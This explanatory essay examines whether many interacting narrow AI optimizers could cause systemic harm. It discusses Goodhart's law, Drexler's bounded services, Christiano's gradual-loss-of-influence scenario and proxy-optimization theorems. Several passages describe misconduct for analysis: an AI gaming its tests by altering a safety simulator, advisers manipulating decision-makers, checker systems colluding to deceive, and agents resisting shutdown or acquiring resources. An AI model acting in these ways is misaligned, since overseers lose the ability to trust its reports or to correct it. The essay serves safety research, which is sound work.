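# Systemic risk from interacting narrow AI systems without general agents

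## Narrow optimizers, proxies and harms that no single system causes

Much of the AI in daily use does one job, such as setting the price of an airline seat, predicting when a parcel will arrive or scoring a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Each of these systems works on a single measured number. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that AI safety research has mostly studied one system at a time. The best-known concern in this research is that a system could become capable enough to form its own plans and carry them out against people's wishes. A different question is whether large numbers of single-purpose systems, connected through markets, supply chains and public institutions, could together cause large or lasting harm even though none of them plans anything. If they could not, keeping AI narrow would be a way to keep it safe.

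### Optimizers, agents and proxies

A narrow optimizer is a model or program that improves one measured quantity within one task and makes no plans outside it. For example, a supermarket's milk-ordering program uses past sales to predict next week's demand, then orders enough to fill the shelf without much waste. A general agent pursues goals across many kinds of task by making and revising its own plans. A human assistant arranging a wedding does this when they find that another couple has the hall, move the date and call the caterer again. An AI system that does the same with a browser, an email account and a payment card is also a general agent.

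The line between agents and simpler systems is not sharp. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but admit that it is not always clear which systems qualify. They also think that many of the dangers they describe arise among simpler systems, with less severe effects. A large part of the dispute is about how much less severe those effects are.

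A narrow optimizer needs a numerical target, but people's goals are seldom numbers. Designers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, as a restaurant's star rating stands in for the quality of its dinners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a correlation between a measure M and a goal V in past data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. In the restaurant example, the past ratings came from diners who had simply eaten there. Once the owner uses a program to choose the menu, the lighting and the moment to ask for a review in order to raise the rating, the conditions that produced the old correlation have changed, and it may no longer hold.

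Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, when school league tables in England counted the pupils who reached a grade C, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, because extra teaching for a pupil already sure of a B could not change the count.

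Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a list of four from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is "regressional" Goodhart, which the paper illustrates with a basketball team picked on height alone. Height and skill correlate imperfectly, so the team will play worse than its height suggests. The same team can illustrate the other three. Among the very tallest people alive, the correlation breaks down because extreme height often brings illness ("extremal"). Thick soles add height but no skill ("causal"), and candidates who know the rule will stand on tiptoe ("adversarial"). The extremal kind is especially awkward to test for because it may not appear under weak optimization, so a proxy can pass every check this year and fail next year when optimization is stronger.

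How much harm strong optimization does depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and optimization picks the top scorer from a huge number of options. That option will have either a very high true value or a very large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three possible outcomes as optimization gets stronger. If very high values are more common than very large errors (in statistical terms, the goal has the heavier tail), the top scorer tends to be good and optimizing the proxy remains useful. This is "benign" Goodhart. As large errors become more common, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls towards zero and further optimization achieves nothing, which is the "weak" form. In the "strong" form, the correlation turns negative and further optimization makes the real outcome worse.

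These results assume, among other things, that error and goal vary independently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare, but they constructed a case in which over-optimization occurs when only the errors are prone to extreme values. Proxies are therefore not harmful in themselves, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that stronger optimization need not always hurt the goal. Anyone arguing that proxies will do great harm has to show which kind of error they contain and how strongly they are being optimized.

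### How harm spreads

A bad proxy may hurt only the people who chose it, but an externality is a cost, or sometimes a benefit, that a decision brings to people who had no part in it. A courier firm that scores its drivers on minutes per delivery will get double-parked vans. The vans delay passengers on the bus behind them, but the score doesn't include that delay, and the firm may be happy with its program.

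Harm can also grow through feedback loops. Hammond and colleagues define a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output returns as part of its input, which can dampen or amplify the system's behaviour. For example, a thermostat dampens changes in temperature by switching the heating off when a room is warm, while a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back, producing a howl.

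Whether anyone can break a loop in time depends on how tightly its parts are coupled. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain that a change in one part of a tightly coupled system rapidly affects many others, while a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors with few, limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow had concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic because simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually do the same basic job. They grant that engineers choose tightly coupled designs because these often do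 more, and more efficiently.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails or degrades, rather than just one part. The part whose failure brings down the system may not be an obvious one. In a power grid, for example, it is not necessarily the largest or busiest line. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) explains that in finance the term typically means the collapse of the financial system through connected failures, whereas European Union law ties it to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The paper's review of 86 academic documents found that systemic risks from AI tend to accumulate and seldom come as sudden events, so a search for crashes alone would miss many of the risks described in this literature.

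### A book about flies for $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recalls thinking the price was a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found both new copies priced at nearly $2.8 million.

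He kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller with the name profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. That is growth of nearly 27% a round, enough to double the price every three rounds. Solon (2011) gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. From there the two ratios produce these figures, to the nearest thousand dollars:

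| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,000 | $2,198,000 |
| 1 | $2,194,000 | $2,788,000 |
| 2 | $2,783,000 | $3,537,000 |
| 3 | $3,531,000 | $4,486,000 |
| 10 | $18,652,000 | $23,699,000 |

The arithmetic fits the prices Eisen saw. By the end of the second day he had noted a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would bring it to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April.

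Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Such rules are ordinary. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can have software keep their prices, say, $1 below a rival's. Bordeebook's practice of charging more than its rival looks odder, but Eisen guesses that it had no copy. It had far more good reviews than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra to deal with it, and it would then have to buy the book elsewhere and still make a profit. Both the sellers' motives and their use of software are inferred, and Fortune (2020) calls the two sellers only "apparently" automated. But people typing in prices by hand would be very unlikely to hit the same ratio to several decimal places day after day.

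Both programs were about as simple as a narrow optimizer can be. Each followed a fixed rule that served one margin, reading one number and multiplying it to set the book's price. Neither program estimated the book's value, had a target price, or modeled the other seller, and a price of $23 million served neither program's purpose.

No one could have found the fault by inspecting only one of the rules. Against a rival who undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above roughly 0.17% sends the price up without limit. Bordeebook's 27% was far above that threshold, but the threshold depends on the rival's setting, which bordeebook did not control. If both sellers had undercut by 0.17%, their prices would have fallen by about a third of a percent each round. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise in both prices, and Eisen remarks that neither had such a "sanity check".

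The coupling was also loose. Prices moved once a day, so the sellers had plenty of time to step in, but people can fail to stop even a slow loop because nobody is watching it. If the climb began from an ordinary price of around $135, it took about fifty rounds, or seven weeks, to reach its peak.

### Four kinds of failure

Some, but not all, of these harms come from software bugs. A program that reads pounds as dollars and underprices a whole catalogue, for example, is a faulty component that has failed at its own job, and repairing it ends the trouble. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that traditional safety engineering is based on the assumption that accidents happen this way, so it relies on spare parts, safety margins and barriers that keep one failure from causing another.

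When a sound model optimizes a bad proxy, no part of the system is broken. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, holds that software typically leads to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in surroundings where that behaviour is unsafe. The courier firm's score is an example. Testers can find the problem by examining that system alone, provided they measure the real goal rather than checking the proxy again.

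In an interaction failure, several systems together cause harm although each works as designed. Leveson judges that losses of this type are growing in number and importance. A car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, a reasonable way to stop thieves. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board and drivers could not get them ashore. GeekWire reported a similar case, in which a car-share Toyota would not restart on a ferry and kept another 15 or 20 vehicles from loading.

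Hammond and colleagues produced an interaction failure in simulation. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while the same models without this training failed in 2. Training that made each model better at following its own country's rules thus made the pair worse at coordinating. However, the researchers designed the test around conflicting conventions, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often such failures would occur on real roads.

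Correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at once because they share data, methods or weaknesses, does not require the systems to interact. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given sound applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same scoring model, the chance is one in ten. Backup systems with the same flaw do not help, because they fail too. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to grow if a handful of large models with overlapping training data come to power most AI products.

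Correlation and interaction can occur in the same event. Similar trading programs that read the same price will sell at the same moment (correlation), and their sales then lower the price that all of them read next (interaction). More variety among the programs helps with the correlation, but the feedback loop needs a limit or a delay somewhere in it.

### What would count as evidence

Three tests help in judging any case. The first is whether the harm required an agent. If the harm would still occur with every program replaced by a one-line rule, it did not depend on planning. The second is how large the harm was compared with what people would have caused without the programs, since human traders also panic and human managers also chase targets. The third is whether people reversed it, either by undoing the damage or by removing the cause. The extreme case is lock-in, a situation that people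 no longer have any feasible way to reverse.

The book's pricing failure required no general agent. It did almost no harm, since there is no report of a buyer and cheap used copies were listed on the same page, but the correction didn't last. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19, and on 26 April AskWoody found the one remaining new copy at $976.98. Someone had apparently corrected the price without turning off an automatic pricing rule.

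Opinions differ on whether AI systems could cause enormous, irreversible harm without a general agent. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that advanced AI can take the form of many bounded services, and that this "services world" would be safer than a world of unified agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in the 2019 post "What failure looks like" how people might gradually lose influence to systems that pursue proxies, a scenario often called the "whimper" story. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, sees the danger in competition and tight coupling among systems and firms that may each be doing their own job well. Others answer that people can contain or repair the harm narrow systems do, and that severe danger still requires general agents.

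## The case that a world of bounded AI services is safer

Researchers who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s mostly pictured a superintelligence as a single mind with one overall goal, far better than people at nearly every mental task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the AI products that companies were already selling, which translate text, recognize faces or search the web. He expects such services to multiply until together they can do any task people want done, including building new services, and calls the result "comprehensive AI services". These services would collectively be as capable as the single mind, but no one system would need all the abilities.

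A service in this sense can be far more capable than a milk-ordering program. A good translation service would need to know a lot about chemistry, sport and human motives, and some services would be agents that plan within their task. Drexler wants to limit a system's goals and the resources it may use to pursue them, but he is not very concerned about how much it knows. A world of narrow optimizers is a modest version of his services world, so his arguments should apply to it at least as well.

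### Why a bounded service has no use for power

A bounded AI service has limits on its task, time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a sentence within a fraction of a second, using a fixed amount of computing power, and then stops.

Drexler is answering a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest-sounding goal can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. An agent with that goal would also have a reason to resist shutdown,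 because it couldn't play chess while switched off.

Drexler replies that Bostrom's argument assumes that the agent's final goals concern the future. For example, if a service's only job is to estimate the cost of a bridge by noon, switching it off at one o'clock doesn't interfere with its goal. Spending the morning acquiring more computers than it needs would leave it less time for the estimate. Greater intelligence doesn't change this because, as Bostrom himself holds, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, including small goals with a deadline.

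Training can reinforce the bounds on a service. Drexler argues that optimizing a system harder for one task need not make it more dangerous, as people often assume, because it can limit what else the system can do, just as a race car built for speed cannot carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalize a system for the computing it uses, strong optimization removes abilities that the task does not need, leaving its components no spare capacity to plan world domination. He also separates learning from use. Developers can pool data from many copies of a service, train a new version and test it before release, so the copies in use do not need to rewrite themselves.

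All of this depends on the bounds being complete. A deadline alone is weak protection. In one of Drexler's own examples, a system trained by trial and error has free access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid, which need not take long. The score must also count the side effects that matter. The courier firm's program left bus passengers out of its score, and a tighter deadline would not have added them. Boundedness removes a motive for seizing power but does little to fix the problem of bad proxies.

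### A bridge divided among services

Suppose a transport authority wants a railway bridge over an estuary. In the scenario that worries Bostrom, someone tells one powerful agent to get the bridge built, and the agent uses whatever means work. Drexler sketches a different arrangement for engineering design, in which separate services handle the conversation with the client, the technical specification, the search for designs and the screening of results. Adapted to the bridge, it might run like this:

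| Stage | What the service receives | What it returns | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Conversations with the authority | Written requirements, such as two tracks and 40 metres of clearance for ships | Whether these are the right requirements |
| Design | The requirements and a site survey | Several candidate designs | Which approaches to rule out early |
| Testing | One candidate at a time | Its simulated behaviour in storms and ship collisions | How much risk is acceptable |
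| Costing | The same candidate and current prices | An estimate with a range | The budget |
| Review | The design, test results and costs | A list of faults and likely objections | Which objections need a new design |
| Shortlist | The candidates that survive | Their costs, benefits and risks side by side | Which bridge to build, if any |

Each service's task ends when it delivers its document, and the task of getting the bridge built stays with the authority. Drexler regards the human decisions as part of the product rather than an obstacle to it, because the point of design is to find out what people want and provide it. AI can help with this too. For example, one reviewer could be a model trained on news, law and fiction to predict what people will object to, such as running the approach road through a cemetery because that route is cheapest.

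An adviser could still manipulate the authority by making its favourite design look better than it is. Drexler's remedy is to change how developers score the advice. Suppose design A would be worth 10 to the authority, which has a 50% chance of accepting it, while design B would be worth 7 and has a 90% chance. An adviser scored on what eventually happens expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from recommending A and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 from recommending B. It will recommend B, and it can raise its expected score further by manipulating the authority into being more likely to accept. If developers instead score each design on its worth given that the authority accepts it, the adviser compares 10 with 7. The chance of acceptance no longer affects the score, so the adviser has no reason to manipulate the authority. Drexler concedes that a market may reward manipulative advisers anyway, since the most appealing advice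 may sell best.

The AI researcher Nate Soares warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler answers that cancer research consists of many tasks, from running experiments to allocating money, and that people can oversee them separately. In a review of Drexler's report, Peter McCluskey guessed that human checks on the subtasks would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with a single agent (quoted in Hanson 2019, *How Lumpy AI Services?*). McCluskey could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use an agent, but found the cancer example close enough to be "unsettling".

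Drexler expects people to hand over decisions in which speed is critical, such as missile guidance and financial trading, because anyone who refuses will lose to competitors who accept. He thinks people will keep the large, slow decisions, since a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also propose excellent options, and a person in a hurry could choose quickly from the list. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is less confident that people will keep these decisions. He argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. The services might then consolidate into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value, which by Ngo's account Drexler also considers dangerous.

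For narrow optimizers, the exception for fast decisions may matter more than the argument about chief executives. Prices, advertising bids, trades and delivery routes change too often for anyone to approve each change. People choose the settings and limits, and the systems then act without the step-by-step approvals that the bridge authority uses.

### Why collusion is hard to arrange

Checks on an AI system do little good if the checkers collude with it. Some AI safety researchers have argued that superintelligent systems would cooperate to deceive people, so adding more of them would not help. Drexler considers such collusion fragile. It is hardest to sustain among many different actors that each make a single, mostly hidden decision, when one defector is enough to ruin the scheme. Designers can choose these conditions, and Drexler thinks they would often want to anyway, because varied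 proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

If the bridge's design service tries to hide a weak joint, every reviewer must keep quiet for the deception to work, even though reviewers earn their scores by finding faults. Developers can run each reviewer as a frozen copy with no memory of earlier jobs, so it cannot return a favour or build a reputation for loyalty. They can also withhold information about who else is reviewing. If each of five reviewers independently has a one-in-five chance of joining the deception, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. This is why Drexler can say that adding more untrustworthy components may make the whole more trustworthy.

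The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Five copies of one reviewer may all make the same mistake without colluding, like the ten lenders with a shared scoring model. Drexler asks for systems with different histories, knowledge and roles, which would help against both collusion and shared blind spots, but buyers would have to insist on real differences, not just different brand names.

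Drexler's argument is about sets of question-answering systems that somebody assembles, choosing the members and what each one knows, which is not how markets form. The two booksellers on Amazon were few in number and could see each other's prices every day, two conditions that Drexler lists as making collusion easier. As far as anyone can tell, they did not collude. But the argument gives much better grounds for trusting a well-designed panel of reviewers than for expecting rival pricing programs to remain rivals, an expectation that economists have tested directly.

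### How lumpy the services will be

The economist Robin Hanson calls a service "lumpy" if it covers a wide range of tasks that would be much less efficient to split up. In his view, a very lumpy AI with the wrong values would be frightening, and powerful AI is safer if it comes as many specific services, often from separate firms, each with a task too small to make taking over the world worthwhile.

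Hanson compares the fear of giant AI systems with the prediction of Marx and Engels that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Most scholars now doubt that unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm tends to produce in-house whatever needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract, and to buy the rest. The transport authority can easily buy a cost estimate, because both sides know what one is. Buying good judgment about the whole project is harder, and lumps seem most likely in services of that kind.

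Many small suppliers would make some kinds of control easier. Hanson observes that in an economy of small firms, actions seem more visible and competition constrains those actions better. The authority could compare five estimates and drop a supplier whose figures were bad. Requests between services would also leave a record. In Drexler's example, a system for organizing food production suddenly calls on services for making nerve poisons. A monitor could flag that request without understanding how either system works inside.

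However, a buyer who can control each supplier may not be able to control their combined effect. If 500 firms supply the services behind a city's traffic, a buyer can discipline any of them, but perhaps no firm has the data or the duty to notice that together they are sending lorries past a school. Competition also disciplines suppliers only on what their customers measure. Hanson wants governments to remove the things that favour large technology firms, and one of these is the fixed cost of complying with regulation. Expensive safety rules could therefore produce the lumps he wants to avoid. Drexler does not assume that suppliers will be small. He thinks a services world is compatible with strong centralization, and that fast progress with private tools could leave one organization far ahead.

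Several critics expect large, unified systems for technical reasons. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report in a 2019 post of the same name, agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In machine learning, training one system from end to end had tended to beat assembling it from designed parts. Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Hanson answers that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that beginners have always overestimated how easy it is to build large software without such structure.

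The disagreement is mostly about what people will build. Ngo doubts that a services world will last, but still thinks a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

### From safe services to a safe whole

A system of services may be dangerous even if no single service is. Ngo remarks that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, yet the lobes together make a person with open-ended goals. Drexler's scheme is supposed to prevent this by having each service perform a specific task that people know about. But something must still decide which services to call and in what order. Ngo suspects that an overseer able to do this for long, complicated projects would need broad knowledge and a long time horizon, and so would itself be unbounded. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services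 as well, which leads back to the dispute about lumps.

Drexler's points about deadlines, costs and honest advice concern single services. He argues separately that a collection of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the members' goals, some members may be competing, and an outsider can deal with one of them and ignore the rest. This is persuasive against the idea that services would naturally merge into a single mind that schemes to do harm. But the lack of a common goal also leaves the group without a plan to avoid harm, and Drexler cites the finding from game theory that rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have had.

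Suppose thirty authorities are each building a bridge, and each authority's costing service finds that the same steel mill is cheapest. All thirty order from it in the same week. The mill falls behind, its price jumps, and all thirty services switch at once to the next cheapest mill, where the same thing happens. Every estimate was correct for the price it used. No service stepped outside its task or colluded with another, and reviewers looking at any one bridge would find nothing wrong.

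Drexler accepts that such things will happen. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and writes that following his model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors or favorable world outcomes", even with good intentions. He also calls for research into when linked services might start to behave like a risky agent. But he thinks developers would meet these problems often and learn to avoid the designs that cause them, and that this is easier than restraining a superintelligence that rewrites itself. That seems right for services that one developer combines and can redesign, but the thirty authorities have no developer in common.

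Other dangers in the report come from what people do with services that work well. Criminals and hostile governments could use them, and legitimate uses could disrupt employment, privacy and military security. Drexler expects these conventional risks to arrive sooner than most people think. He also worries about services that please the people they harm, and mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included making conversations last as long as possible. People could also use the services to build general agents. Drexler (2023), in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, says that dangerous ones could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

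Drexler expects an economy of AI services to move towards much of what a power-seeking agent would want, even if no such agent exists. This is the report's most awkward concession for anyone hoping that bounding each service will keep the whole system in check. Useful services stay in operation, competition improves the technology, and successful services attract more resources. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, and insists that they no more amount to a will than an ecosystem's tendencies do. A tropism does not lie to its overseers or plan against them, but it has no off switch, and people who wanted to stop it would have to change the many local incentives that keep it going.

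## The case that many proxy optimizers could slowly take influence from people

The whimper story in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes where Drexler's tropisms could lead. People hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at raising measurable numbers. People get richer for a while, but by the time they want to change course, they no longer can. Christiano doubts that failure will take the form of a powerful, malicious AI surprising its creators. A second part of the post describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and it ends in sudden collapse. The whimper story doesn't involve such systems, so some readers have taken it as an argument about special-purpose AI, although Christiano has said he did not mean narrow systems.

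### How proxies come to steer institutions

Christiano argues that machine learning should improve persuasion faster than it improves honest advice, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale, and trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages on people like him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick score for whether the help was any good, so they have to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good result. For the same reason, machine learning should do more to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and more to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well.

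Institutions favoured measurable goals long before machine learning. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity and which affects officers' pay and promotion. Officers learned to leave crimes out of the records. Clarke reports that recorded crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke thinks CompStat may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, since the departments had introduced other successful measures at the same time. But crime fell a lot even by the officers' estimate, so the case is better evidence that targets corrupt records than that they make cities less safe.

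Christiano expects machine learning to take this much further, even as the measures being optimized continue to improve. Firms would eventually maximize profit mostly through customer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Police forces that minimize complaints would suppress them and hide their own failures. Legislators would get laws that seem to address problems, along with persuasive accounts of why the problems are going away. Advisers would tell investors who want to do good with their profits that they have done it.

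At first people notice these problems and fix them. If complaints to the police fall suspiciously fast, a city can add a survey of residents or ban the worst tricks for lowering the count. As the systems become more complicated, unaided people can no longer work out the right fixes, so they search for those by trial and error too. They then need a measure to judge the fixes by, and that measure can also mislead them. An office that keeps whichever police reforms raise public trust the most will keep them whether or not the police have earned that trust.

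In the last stage, large attempts at reform meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". If a reform would lower profits, approval ratings and reported feelings of safety for a few years, every system that pushes one of those numbers up will tend to work against it, even without any conspiracy. Countries that slow down anyway fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts that there will be any moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Anyone who looked at the page could see that the $23 million price of the book about flies was absurd, but in the whimper story the figures look excellent, and well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

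### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Christiano offers a story without measurements or proofs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model its central step mathematically. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so only states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and no attribute sᵢ can fall below a minimum bᵢ. Designers give the system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

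They prove that if the system settles on a state that is best for the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy measures, and get a higher score, so the state would not have been the best one.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, which means that each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximizes happiness alone. Starting from 3 of each, it might take this route:

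| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty traded for happiness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Further trading | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Maximum happiness | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Early on, the proxy works well and brings the total close to its maximum. The damage comes late, when gaining the last 0.05 of happiness lowers beauty by 0.70. Someone who judged the system by its first results would recommend continuing to optimize the proxy.

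Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this pattern in a model of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the designers count only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. In the paper's simulations, every pair of counted attributes eventually left people worse off than at the start.

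Maximizing a proxy does not always cause harm. If the system in Neth's example starts with only 2 of each attribute, true value is 4, and maximizing happiness raises it to 4.25. Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which pushing the proxy to its maximum must leave people worse off than doing nothing. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The example meets this condition if it starts with 3 of each attribute, but not with 2. Crude targets are thus most dangerous where things are already going fairly well in ways that nobody measures. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that no best state has all the omitted attributes at their floors. Where it holds, fully optimizing the proxy will miss the best outcome, though the result may still be better than the present.

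Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had relied on a different condition, compactness. Loosely, it means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This tends to happen when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources than the last. Given compactness, they prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that the omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far, as the example starting at 2 and 2 shows. Compactness also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score, although proxies can plainly do harm on such a scale too.

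None of these proofs shows how quickly optimization reaches its end state, and in practice it may stop long before then. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings, according to the conference's meta-review. The paper also models a single optimizer with enough control to reach the best state for its proxy. In contrast, a milk-ordering program controls a few shelves, and a thousand programs with different targets would interfere with one another.

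The argument still partly applies to many narrow optimizers. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where the omitted attributes have no representative. If many systems draw on the same limited resource, such as people's attention or a city's budget, then each attribute included in at least one system's proxy has a system working to increase it. Only people defend the attributes that no proxy includes. How far those attributes fall depends on how hard the systems push and how well people resist, neither of which can be determined from the theorem.

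### How strong the optimizer has to be

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to expect less harm from weak systems. They study an AI with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The designers need to supply so much because they must describe enough safe outcomes that at least one is within reach in every situation. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. They also prove that some proxy, pursued with limited force, gives better results than the starting point, even if it contains very little information about what people want.

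One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A narrow optimizer that controls the thresholds could loosen them, since it only has to find that looser settings produce fewer outages. Altering the simulator requires a much broader range of actions. If the simulator is left unaltered, an independent safety test has a good chance of exposing the problem.

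Limiting how hard a system optimizes offers protection, but nobody knows exactly where to set the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on the gap between the proxy and the real goal, and they cannot write the real goal down. The paper recommends leaving a margin by stopping training early or using a less capable model. It also argues that continued optimization leads to an irreversible loss of control, but that argument is about general-purpose systems that act as agents.

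People can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can keep improving true value if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. If it also leaves the omitted attributes untouched between updates, the process reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that to choose the right updates, people must measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need proxies. Neth's less demanding alternative is to stop whenever things start getting worse. That requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but the whimper story is largely about how people could lose that sense.

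### Five ways of getting stuck

People have often chosen bad targets and later dropped them, so the argument is incomplete without a reason they could not do so this time. Clarke found Christiano's post unclear on this point and, assuming AI already runs a very large part of the economy, set out five mechanisms that could produce lock-in.

Collective action problems arise when each actor gains by using a bad proxy even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. A police chief may realize that predictive software is biased and still keep it, because hiring staff to deal with the bias would use up the budget for reducing reported crime. Regulatory capture occurs when those who profit from the systems persuade governments not to regulate them. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the American government in 2019. Ambiguity also favours the status quo, because its defenders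 can point to rising figures while its critics have only a sense that life could be better.

Clarke illustrates dependency with electricity. If researchers found that it would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to refute the research, but they would hardly switch the power off. Dependency deepens if AI replaces most doctors and lawyers, because the schools that train them then close and the skills disappear. Opposition comes from the AI systems themselves, when their pursuit of a target works against attempts to change it. Clarke uses dependency and opposition to explain how a delay in fixing the problem could become permanent. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also thought these two mattered most.

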